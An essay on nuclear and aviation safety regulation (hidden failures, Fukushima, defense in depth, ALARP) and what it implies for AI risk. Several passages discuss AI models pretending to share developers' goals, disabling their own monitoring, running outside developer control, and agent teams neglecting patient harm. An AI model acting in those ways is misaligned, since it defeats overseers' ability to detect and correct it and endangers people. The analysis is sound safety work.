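A backup is also useless if it has already failed and nobody has noticed. Before the 2024 rule, FAA regulations allowed the agency to certify an airplane in which one hidden failure plus one more could cause a catastrophe. The FAA blamed some past accidents and incidents partly on weak standards for hidden failures.

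Manufacturers must now eliminate significant hidden failures where practical, and otherwise minimize how long they can last. If two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must also show that further protection is impractical and that, once the hidden failure has happened, the chance of the catastrophe is remote. Under FAA guidance, "remote" means on the order of 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less. The hidden failures that could combine with any given second failure must also have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000. Inspections needed to keep a design within these limits become mandatory.

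An example with invented figures shows why the FAA added a limit on the hidden failure itself. An airplane has a main control unit and a backup, and each fails once in ten million hours. Nobody checks the backup during the airplane's 60,000-hour life. Averaged over that life, the chance that the backup has already failed is 0.3%, so the probability of losing both units is

0.003 × 10⁻⁷ = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

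This comfortably meets the one-in-a-billion figure. By the end of their service lives, however, about 6 in every 1,000 of these airplanes are flying with a failed backup, so one more failure would cause a crash. To satisfy the new rule, mechanics would have to check the backup at least every 10,000 hours. The average risk was acceptable, but the risk to particular airplanes and their passengers was much higher.

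### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor shut down as intended. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and stuck open, so cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close, and the operators believed it had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut back the flow because they thought the system contained too much water, and about half of the core melted.

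This was a small loss-of-coolant accident that the emergency pumps could have handled, but the safety analysis had assumed the operators would let them run. The single-failure rule didn't help either, because the accident combined a stuck valve, a misleading light and a mistaken diagnosis.

The Reactor Safety Study had identified this type of accident four years earlier. It found that small leaks and operating disturbances were main contributors to the risk of core damage, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General. Regulators had paid more attention to huge pipe breaks. After the accident, an inquiry that the NRC set up under the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin recommended using quantitative risk assessment more, to supplement the design-basis approach.

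The design basis did protect the public, though partly by luck. The rules limited hydrogen production to the amount released if 1% of the fuel tubing reacted with steam. By later estimates, nearly half of it did. The hydrogen burned inside the containment building and raised the pressure to about half of what the building was designed to withstand. The building contained the explosion, which its designers had not planned for, because they had made it strong enough for a large pipe break.

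### Fukushima

At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the list contained the right kind of accident at the wrong size. TEPCO, the company that owned the plant, had considered several tsunami heights before the earthquake of March 11, 2011:

| Year | Height at the plant | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | Original design, based on a tsunami from Chile in 1960 |
| 2002 | 5.7 m | TEPCO's reassessment |
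| 2008 | up to 15.7 m | TEPCO's internal calculation for a large earthquake off Fukushima |
| 2009 | 6.1 m | TEPCO's updated assessment |
| 2011 | about 14–15 m | The actual tsunami |

The ground around the four oldest reactors was 10 meters above sea level. The earthquake cut the plant's connection to the grid, and the emergency generators started. The tsunami then flooded most of them and much of the electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down. The plant had many generators, but most depended on equipment that the same water could reach. One air-cooled generator survived and kept the two newest reactors safe.

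TEPCO derived its 2008 figure from a government panel's 2002 assessment. The panel had put the chance of a major tsunami-producing earthquake within 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench off Japan's northeast coast, and at about 6% for any particular stretch. A 6% chance over 30 years is roughly 1 in 500 per year. Even if only one such earthquake in ten sent a wave that high to the plant, the frequency would be about 1 in 5,000 per year, well within the range that British inspectors would expect a design to cover.

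TEPCO's managers asked a civil engineering society to study the question further and built no new defenses in the meantime. The company told the regulator about the 15.7-meter estimate on March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami. In 2012, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament found that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power.

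Acting on the 2008 estimate might not have been enough. In 2022, Japan's Supreme Court rejected claims against the government partly because the tsunami was larger than predicted and came from a different direction, so a seawall based on the estimate would probably not have stopped it. This is a good argument against relying on a seawall, but watertight doors or generators on higher ground would have helped whichever direction the water came from. The Onagawa plant, which was closer to the epicenter, faced a tsunami of about 13 meters, but its builders had put it nearly 15 meters above sea level, and its reactors shut down safely.

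The list also omitted a long loss of all alternating-current power. Japan's design guidelines had exempted plants from preparing for one, because workers could be expected to restore the grid or repair the generators.

Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012, and the new one made plants reassess their tsunami hazard, protect essential equipment from flooding and prepare for severe accidents before they could restart. The NRC ordered American plants to prepare portable pumps and generators for external events beyond the design basis. A portable generator is useful whatever has disabled the permanent ones, so these orders also help with accidents that aren't on the list. The current British draft also expects operators of the most hazardous facilities to analyze severe accidents on the assumption that their other analyses may be wrong, and not to dismiss an accident just because it is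 unlikely.

### Who chooses the list

For large American reactors, the list has traditionally come from a chapter of the NRC's review guidance. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule from July 2026, acknowledges that the agency's general definitions contain no criteria for selecting these events, and would add frequency thresholds. The NRC has added requirements as it learned more from operating plants, including rules for a total loss of alternating-current power and for a reactor that fails to shut down when it should.

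In Britain, the plant's operator compiles the list and ONR judges it. The draft principles let the operator leave out faults inside the plant that are expected less often than about once in 100,000 years. For natural hazards such as floods, the design should withstand an event severe enough that a worse one is expected only once in 10,000 to 100,000 years. The basic limit on the radiation dose to somebody off the site also depends on how often a fault is expected. It is 1 millisievert for faults more frequent than once in 1,000 years, and 100 millisieverts for those expected between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 years.

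The design-basis approach therefore still uses probability, but mostly at the start, to decide which events to include. A clean record can't verify the frequencies of these events any better than it can verify a risk target. However, the regulator needs only a rough frequency for each initiating event, rather than a reliable total across every combination of events and equipment failures. A rough estimate is enough when an event is clearly above or below the cutoff. When an event is near the cutoff, the decision to include or exclude it can have serious consequences, as the Fukushima tsunami showed.

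The cutoff also gives operators a reason to define events narrowly. Suppose a plant has ten similar pipes, and one or another of them breaks once every 20,000 years on average. That event belongs on the British list. If the operator counts each pipe separately, each break is expected only once in 200,000 years, and none of the ten is on the list. ONR's draft warns against dividing events this way to avoid the requirements.

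Experts can also disagree about an event that has been on the list for decades. A complete break of the largest pipe is expensive to design for and very unlikely. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Changes to Loss-of-Coolant Accident Technical Requirements* (2005) proposed letting owners follow a voluntary alternative based partly on risk. The rule in force in July 2026 still covered breaks up to and including that of the largest pipe.

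For hazards with no usable frequency, the British draft allows a "maximum credible event", which the operator has to justify. This option looks attractive for AI, though someone still has to decide which events are credible.

### Could a list cover what AI might do?

A list of accidents can replace a risk target only if it bounds what can happen. Any accident missing from the list must either be one that the same protections would handle or be rare enough to neglect. Physics helps set these bounds for reactors, because a pipe break can be no larger than the largest pipe, and engineers know how much heat the fuel will produce.

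Some uses of AI come close to meeting this condition. Suppose a hospital's scheduling model can only propose changes to a calendar. The designers can assume the worst direct result, a calendar full of bad appointments, and also assume that the software meant to catch bad proposals has failed. The system passes if the staff could still notice the problem and restore yesterday's calendar. Nobody has to predict why the model would misbehave, because the limit on its access bounds the worst case, as the size of the largest pipe does.

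A general-purpose model that millions of people can use has no comparable limit. A developer could list misuse scenarios, such as help with making a nerve agent or attacking a power grid, and build safeguards against each. But attackers, unlike earthquakes, respond to safeguards by looking for whatever the developer left out.

Nuclear regulators also have a partial answer for sabotage. The NRC defines a "design-basis threat", which specifies the attackers that a plant's security force must be able to stop. An AI regulator could similarly specify an attacker with a biology degree, $10,000 and three months to extract usable weapon instructions. Testers would play that role with the developer's best safeguard switched off, and the model would fail if they succeeded. An inspector could check the result without estimating how many such attackers exist. The weakness is a cliff edge, because an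 attacker only slightly more skilled than the specified one might find a way around the safeguards and publish it, and then anyone could copy it.

Loss of control is harder to bound. Researchers have listed possible pathways, including those scored in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, but nothing shows that the worst one is on the list. A more capable model might also find routes that its predecessor could not use. The NRC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, have raised a milder version of this concern about new types of reactor. Their *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) points out that some existing US requirements reflect experience with water-cooled reactors, and that analyzing the same events may not be enough for designs with unfamiliar coolants and little operating history. There is even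 less reason to expect a list of accidents to carry over from one AI model to a much more capable one.

The method also needs a limit with a known connection to harm. The 2,200 °F limit is useful because experiments have shown what happens to fuel tubes at high temperatures. An AI developer can set a capability threshold, such as a maximum score on a hacking test, but nobody knows at what score serious harm becomes likely. Testers can be conservative by removing the safeguards, giving the model the best available tools and counting a score just below the threshold as crossing it. This creates a margin measured in test points, but its effect on safety is unknown.

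Listing dangerous states instead of scenarios is a more promising approach. ONR's draft notes that many different nuclear plant accidents tend to lead to a limited set of severe accident states, so designers can protect against those states without predicting each cause. After Three Mile Island, American plants adopted emergency procedures based on symptoms, which operators could follow without first identifying the accident. For AI, the states might include a model running on computers outside the developer's control, or a model that has disabled its own monitoring. The developer would assume that each state had already occurred and show that people could still detect it and limit the damage.

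This would cover causes that nobody had thought of, as long as every route to catastrophe passed through one of the listed states. Some routes might not. For example, a model could persuade its users to do something disastrous while staying on the developer's computers with its monitoring switched on.

The list would also need revising much faster than older industries revise their rules. An advisory group recommended common limits on hidden aircraft failures in 2010, European regulators adopted them in 2020, and the FAA followed in 2024. Aircraft designs change slowly enough for that pace to work. A list of AI accidents that took 14 years to agree on would be based on models developers had replaced long ago.

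## Defense in depth and the problem of shared failures

A design basis protects against the accidents on its list. Defense in depth is partly a hedge against gaps in the list, because a later layer may stop an accident that the designers of earlier layers never considered. The containment building did this at Three Mile Island. But extra layers help much less if the same cause can defeat all of them.

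### Five levels of protection

ONR's draft principles set out five levels, based on international standards. They can be applied to the large coolant pipe whose failure reactor designers have to assume:

| Level | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults | Builders make the pipe from tough steel with a margin of strength, and inspectors check it for cracks |
| 2 | Detect and control abnormal operation | A sensor picks up a small leak, and operators shut the reactor down before the pipe breaks |
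| 3 | Control accidents within the design basis | The pipe breaks, and emergency pumps keep the fuel cool |
| 4 | Control severe accidents | The pumps fail and fuel melts, but crews bring in portable pumps and the containment building holds |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a release | Radioactive material escapes, and the authorities evacuate the neighbors |

Each level should make up for a failure of the one before it, and the levels should be independent where possible. ONR also wants the reliable barriers to come early, so that the plant rarely depends on the later ones. At Fukushima, a single flood disabled much of the equipment needed for levels 3 and 4.

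An inspector can easily check that a plant has something at each level, but it is harder to say how much protection is enough.

### The dispute of 1999

*The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999), a letter with an attached paper from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the NRC's chairman, describes two schools of thought, which it calls structuralist and rationalist.

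Structuralists want layers for their own sake. They ask what would happen if each barrier failed and write the answers into the regulations. A plant must have a containment building and an emergency plan, however unlikely it is to need them.

Rationalists start with a numerical limit and calculate whether the plant meets it. They add layers of defense only to compensate for uncertainty in the calculation. Suppose the limit on large releases of radioactive material is 1 in 100,000 per year, and the calculated frequency of core damage is 1 in a million per year. The plant would meet the limit even without a containment building. The committee accepted that the rationalist view could in principle justify leaving it out.

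The argument for the structuralist approach is that calculations leave things out. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999) names incompleteness as the main weakness of PRA. A layer of protection required at every plant might stop an accident that no analyst thought of. The NRC's *Certified Minutes of the ACRS/ACNW Joint Subcommittee Meeting* (2000) record that Dana Powers, the committee's chairman, saw a paradox in the rationalist approach, because engineers would be using an analysis to decide where they need protection against that analysis being wrong.

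The rationalists also had a good case. The committee wrote its letter because it had seen "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth" block changes that the calculations supported, such as new limits on leaks from steam generator tubes. When designers added protections without analyzing the whole plant, they also missed some significant accident sequences that were found only through PRA. The structuralist question also has no stopping point, since one can always ask what happens if the last barrier fails.

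The paper proposed a compromise, with the structuralist view at the top and the rationalist view below it. Every plant would have to balance preventing accidents with limiting their consequences, whatever the calculations showed. At lower levels, engineers would add protection where the calculations were weak. For example, analysts were largely guessing how many fires would be large enough and close enough to damage the cables of several backup systems at once. The letter therefore suggested strict controls and regular inspections in places where a fire could do this. The fire calculations also ignored smoke, so regulators might require barriers against it.

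The paper predicted that the rationalist view would provide the stronger foundation once PRA improved, but it conceded that neither view offered a reliable way to tell when a plant had enough defense in depth.

The structuralist case is stronger for frontier AI, where the risk calculations are much worse. Powers thought defense in depth developed because the first reactor engineers had little operating experience and were very unsure how likely accidents were or how bad they could be. AI developers are in a similar position. But a rule that simply requires several layers can give a false sense of security.

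### How much a small overlap costs

Suppose a system has three layers of protection, each of which fails one time in ten, and harm occurs only if all three fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a common cause that defeats all three layers at once. That cause strikes with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Each layer also fails for its own reasons with probability 0.09. The total is

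0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.0107,

or about 1 in 93. Making a tenth of the failures common has made the system more than ten times worse. The same formula shows which improvements help:

| Layers | Share of failures in common | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1% | 1 in 508 |
| 3 | 5% | 1 in 171 |
| 3 | 10% | 1 in 93 |
| 4 | 10% | 1 in 99 |

A fourth layer barely reduces the risk, and even a hundred layers would not get the chance of harm below 1 in 100. Halving the overlap between the layers nearly halves the risk, so a developer with three layers should usually look for what they have in common before building a fourth.

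With layers this unreliable, testers could measure the overlap. In 1,000 trials, they would expect one triple failure if the layers were independent and about 11 if a tenth of the failures were shared. Reliable layers are much harder to test. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers hypothetical programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, any two will fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose the true figure is once in ten million hours, so only about 1% of each program's failures are shared. Testers who ran the programs for 100 years would have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. If they concluded that the programs were independent, their estimate of the risk would be more than 300 times too low.

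An experiment can show that unreliable programs fail together, but it can't show that very reliable ones don't. Ruling out joint failures takes about as much testing as verifying the risk target directly, and the separate layers were supposed to make that testing unnecessary.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers once hoped to get around this by having separate teams write the same program. A computer would run all the versions and use the majority's answer, so that one team's mistake would be outvoted. Butler and Finelli calculated that if three versions run once a second and each fails once in a million runs, the combined system has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing per hour, provided the versions fail independently. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

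Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption. They had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system that used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted, and 27 did.

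Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight of them failed at once. Butler and Finelli report that the result ruled out independence at the 99% confidence level, and that other researchers' experiments confirmed it.

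Two programs can fail together even if their programmers worked separately. Littlewood and Rushby (2010), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that this is because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million inputs. But because both fail only on the hard inputs, the actual rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or once in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher.

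This is why Butler and Finelli refused to assume independence by default. Engineers can give two computers separate power supplies and shield them from each other, so they have good reason to expect the hardware to fail independently. They can't similarly isolate programmers from the difficulty of the problem they are all solving.

### AI systems make the same mistakes too

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the initial tests. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the programs made the same geometry mistake. They calculated the circle that passes through three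 points, but the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them, which can be different.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, more than half of the individual failures came from one very unreliable program, which the other two members of a group could outvote. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Nearly all the groups that still failed did so about 419 times, most likely because at least two of their members had made the same mistake.

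Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, or 24% when one model wrote all five. Changing a model's instructions made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as those at the limits of what the problem allowed. Safety layers are most important in unusual situations, so testing them on ordinary cases could make them look more independent than they are.

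These studies examined programs, but developers also use AI models to check other models' work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer, so better models may not make better independent checkers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. As *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, agreement between two models does not show whether both are right or both are wrong.

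### Do alignment techniques share weaknesses?

Alignment techniques are methods of making a model behave as its developers intend. Dung and Mai (2025) examined seven of them in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* to see which of seven conditions could make each one fail.

Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models. In the first, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the ones they prefer. In the second, another AI does the rating. The third uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model. Dung and Mai judged that all three could fail under the same five conditions:

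- AI abilities advance very far or very suddenly.
- The model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model behave badly in general.
- Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- The model behaves well in training but differently in new situations.

A company that used all three would have three techniques but much less than three layers' worth of protection.

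Other combinations look better, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, which might expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjusts them. By Dung and Mai's ratings, the only weakness these two techniques clearly share is bad behavior in new situations. But Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general-purpose system trained through debate, and it is unclear whether debate would work in practice.

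Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and their ratings are judgments rather than measurements. For one technique, in which a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems to solve, they rule out deception and collusion as weaknesses in their summary table but say in the text that both may occur. A list of shared weaknesses also cannot provide the percentage needed for the arithmetic. Two techniques might both be vulnerable to deceptive models, but one might fail against nearly all of them and the other against very few.

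They also left out monitoring, safety testing and governance controls, which they consider promising additions because these work so differently. A monitor that watches a model's actions can catch bad behavior that training failed to remove. This advantage shrinks if the monitor is a copy of the same model.

### When adding people, or agents, weakens the checks

Adding a layer can make the others less effective, a possibility the three-layer example left out. Suppose one reviewer misses 10% of the problems. A second reviewer joins, both relax because each expects the other to be careful, and each now misses 40%. Even if their mistakes are otherwise independent, together they miss 16%, more than one careful reviewer would miss alone.

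*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in teams of AI agents. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and money. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent split it among eight others, all running on the same model.

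With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it would harm patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they did notice. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents across the models. Agents in teams mostly stuck to their assigned parts, and none of them took responsibility for the whole program.

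Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most reliable solution was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

The evidence is weaker outside this task. In a second experiment, with agents building a news recommender, the gap was between 3 and 17 points, and only one model's results consistently supported the same explanation. All the models were Anthropic's, and most of the agents were building parts of a product rather than acting as separate safeguards. Still, the reviewers added a layer of checking but often failed to make up for what the team had lost. A regulator that counts reviews would have scored the team with more reviewers higher.

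### Finding layers that fail for different reasons

Defense in depth can replace a risk target only to the extent that the layers fail for different reasons. An inspector can check for some common causes of failure, such as two safeguards relying on the same model, training data or computer, and a rule could forbid developers from counting such safeguards as separate. But the programs in Ron and colleagues' experiment were written by different companies' models in different languages, and many still contained the same mistake. Passing such a check is therefore necessary, but not sufficient, to show that safeguards fail for different reasons.

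A more promising approach is to make one layer very simple. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of software. The other is hard-wired and so much simpler that it might have no design faults at all. If the main system fails once in 1,000 demands, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the simple system contains any design fault, the chance that design faults defeat both on a given demand is at most

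1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000.

The two numbers can be multiplied because the second is the probability that the simple system has a fault, not the rate at which it fails, and whether it has a fault doesn't depend on how hard a particular demand is. The calculation also makes the pessimistic assumption that a faulty simple system fails every time the main system does. The assessor still has to justify both numbers, and doubts about one may be connected to doubts about the other.

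Two large AI models checking each other do not qualify, because no one could credibly say that either might be free of faults. A fixed spending limit, or a switch that physically disconnects a computer, might qualify. Such safeguards work best where the dangerous action is easy to define, as with the hospital model that can only edit a calendar. They do little about a model that gives harmful advice, because stopping it requires recognizing that the advice is harmful, which is as difficult as the original problem.

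Developers can also run the same difficult cases through all their safeguards and count how often the safeguards fail together. Current AI safeguards fail often enough that this count could be informative, unlike the ultra-reliable programs that worried Butler and Finelli. It would still underestimate how often safeguards fail together under deliberate misuse, because attackers look for the cases that every layer misses.

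Some shared failures have organizational causes. Thomas Murley, a former head of reactor regulation at the NRC, told the meeting in 2000 that Chernobyl had made him realize that a poor safety culture could defeat several barriers at once. An AI company's training, testing and monitoring teams may use different methods, but they share managers and a release date.

Layers outside the company are the least likely to share these causes of failure. If somebody used a model to help make a pathogen, doctors could still detect the outbreak and health authorities could still respond, however well or badly the developer had trained its model. It is much harder to say what comparable response could limit the harm from a permanent loss of human control.

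## Reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable

Defense in depth does not specify when an owner can stop adding safety measures. Under the British duty to reduce risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), an owner can stop once the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. This only partly avoids the problem of unverifiable targets. The owner can weigh a single measure against its cost without proving that the plant's total risk is below a limit, but the measure's worth still depends on how likely the accident is, which somebody has to judge.

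### A test from the coal mines

The test comes from Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. The court weighed the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. An employer could skip a precaution only if the sacrifice was grossly out of proportion to the risk.

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 made this a general duty. Employers in Great Britain must protect their workers, and anyone else their work affects, "so far as is reasonably practicable". ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for nuclear inspectors, treats that phrase and ALARP as similar in meaning. The duty covers any reasonably foreseeable risk, even one that has never hurt anyone.

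Inspectors first ask what more the owner could do and why the owner shouldn't do it. ONR doesn't accept a lack of money as a reason, because it holds every company to the same standard, whatever its size or resources.

The word "gross" makes the test favor safety. If a measure costs £1 million and prevents £900,000 of expected harm, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the owner still has to pay for it, because the cost is only slightly more than the benefit.

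### Three regions of risk

The legal duty is the same at every level of risk, but inspectors concentrate on the higher ones. They use a framework that divides risks into three regions, according to the chance per year that a given person will be killed:

| Region | Worker | Member of the public | What inspectors do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Press for urgent improvements and consider a shutdown |
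| Tolerable if ALARP | Between the two limits | Between the two limits | Ask whether the owner could reasonably do more |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Usually leave the owner alone |

The upper limit marks a risk that even people in the most dangerous jobs, such as offshore fishing, would find too high. The lower limit is meant to resemble the everyday risks of crossing the road or taking a train. For radiation accidents that would kill 100 or more people, ONR's draft principles put the upper limit at 1 in 100,000 per year, a hundred times the lower one.

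The region a plant falls in does not determine whether its owner has obeyed the law. An old plant can be unacceptably dangerous even though its owner has done everything reasonably practicable, and the owner of a very safe plant can break the law by leaving out a cheap improvement. Under ALARP alone, a company could run any risk, however large, as long as reducing it was expensive enough. The upper boundary prevents this. British nuclear regulation uses ALARP below a numerical ceiling, so adopting only ALARP would leave out the ceiling.

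### What a safety measure is worth

Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would do £10 billion of harm. A new safety system would halve that chance for the plant's remaining 20 years. Each year it would prevent expected harm of

£10 billion × (1/10,000 − 1/20,000) = £500,000.

Over 20 years that comes to £10 million, if harm in the future counts as much as harm today.

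No law sets how far above £10 million the price has to be before it is grossly disproportionate. ONR's guide cites John Locke, a former head of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, who suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers at the Sizewell B inquiry. For risks to the public, he suggested about two when the risk is low and about ten when it is higher. With a factor of three, the owner in this example has to buy the system at any price up to £30 million.

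Now suppose that the probability could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction:

| Yearly chance of the accident | Value of halving it for 20 years | Most the owner must spend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | £0.1 million | £0.3 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | £10 million | £30 million |
| 1 in 100 | £1 billion | £3 billion |

If the system costs £50 million, the owner may refuse it under the middle estimate of the probability but must buy it under the highest. The range would be wider if engineers were also unsure whether the system halved the risk. The choice of factor matters much less than the probability, since moving from Locke's lowest figure to his highest multiplies the answer by five, while moving from the lowest probability estimate to the highest multiplies it by 10,000.

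The calculation still works in easy cases. A £100,000 measure is worth buying even on the lowest estimate of the risk, and a £5 billion one is too expensive even on the highest. This is useful for AI because some precautions, such as logging what a model does, may be cheap enough to justify without a good estimate of the risk. The calculation is least helpful for expensive precautions, such as delaying a release for months.

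### Good practice in place of a number

Most ALARP decisions are made without this arithmetic. They rely heavily on "relevant good practice", meaning the precautions that usually reduce the risk far enough in similar circumstances. A precaution can be a piece of equipment, a maintenance schedule or a way of training staff. ONR's guide calls the test primarily qualitative and tells inspectors not to accept a cost-benefit analysis as the whole argument.

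In the example, an inspector would ask whether similar plants already have the safety system. If they do, the owner would normally have to install it or show that another measure protects people equally well. The inspector and the owner don't need to agree on whether the chance of the accident is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

Among sources of good practice, codes of practice that a regulator has formally approved carry the most weight, because they have a special legal status. Published guidance from regulators comes next, followed by other written standards and then the unwritten habits of an industry. "Good" means good enough to satisfy the duty, which may be well short of the best anyone has achieved. An owner is free to do something else, but ONR doesn't usually accept less protection than current good practice provides.

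Inspectors can apply the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") test without a numerical risk estimate only by relying on good practice. Other people have already decided that the precaution is worth its cost, usually after years of operating similar equipment and learning from its failures. The inspector can accept their conclusion without repeating the calculation.

That is reasonable for a crane or a pressure vessel. For something new, there may be no earlier conclusion to rely on, and ONR's guide says that good practice is then usually only a starting point. The owner has to list the available options, beginning with the safest, and explain why each rejected option was not reasonably practicable. An inspector can check that the list is complete and the reasons make sense, which helps. But one possible reason is that an option would cost too much for the safety gained, and assessing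 that requires some idea of the risk.

### Did the British duty become a ratchet?

The most prominent recent criticism of ALARP comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the British government set up under the economist John Fingleton to speed up nuclear projects. Its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) accuses both regulators and companies of concentrating on "as low as" and forgetting "reasonably practicable". It argues that the duty sometimes leads to ever lower risks being required for negligible benefit.

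Its clearest example is a radiation dose. Regulators assume that any dose, however small, adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size, an assumption known as the linear no-threshold model. A dose of one millisievert (mSv) then adds about 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000, to a person's chance of dying of cancer. ONR wanted the dose at which the added risk is one in a million, the boundary of the broadly acceptable region:

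(1/1,000,000) ÷ (1/20,000 per mSv) = 0.02 mSv per year.

This became the level, for people living near a nuclear site, below which inspectors would stop asking for improvements. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 mSv.

The 2006 revision of ONR's principles also lowered its dose figures. Estimates of the danger had barely changed, but doses in the industry had fallen. Companies that did better than required had, in effect, made the requirement stricter.

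Defenders answer that the figures only mark the point where inspectors can stop. The Taskforce replies that ONR called them "objectives" and said they reflected modern standards, so designers naturally aimed for them.

Standards of good practice can tighten in the same way. When Hitachi-GE sought approval for a reactor with its spent fuel pool on an upper floor, a standard feature of the type, some inspectors objected, citing a 30-centimeter limit on lifting at Sizewell B, which has a fundamentally different design. One alternative would have required a 230-meter ramp and a redesign of the whole site. ONR eventually accepted the original layout, but the process took a good deal of time and money. Hitachi-GE also added expensive air filters, which reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

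Companies often give in because they expect arguing with the regulator to take more effort than complying. But the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, argued for less demanding earthquake protection at a new building and won, saving about £94 million and nine months. The law already allowed companies to refuse disproportionate measures, so the problem was at least partly that they often didn't try.

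The examples are good evidence that ALARP can waste money on small, routine risks, but much weaker evidence about catastrophes. People can measure a radiation dose and compare it with what they receive from the ground or on a flight, but they have no similar benchmark for a rare accident that kills thousands. The Taskforce accepts that some of the nuclear targets reflect the scale of the hazard and don't have the same problem.

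### How disproportionate is "grossly"?

The Taskforce also wanted to drop the word "gross". In the 2011 Supreme Court case Baker v Quantum, Lord Mance called the test "an unjustified gloss" on an Act that requires employers to do only what is reasonably practicable. According to the Taskforce, some lawyers consider his comment binding and others don't. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, welcomed the proposal to follow Lord Mance's comment. Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, had suggested essentially the same test to the Taskforce.

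Under the Taskforce's version, a company would have to take a precaution if it was proportionate given the hazard, its likelihood, the possible harm, the cost and any official guidance. The company could also consider whether the precaution would prevent a "desirable activity". Separately, the Taskforce asked the government to direct regulators to treat risks in the broadly acceptable region as ALARP unless they had strong reasons not to.

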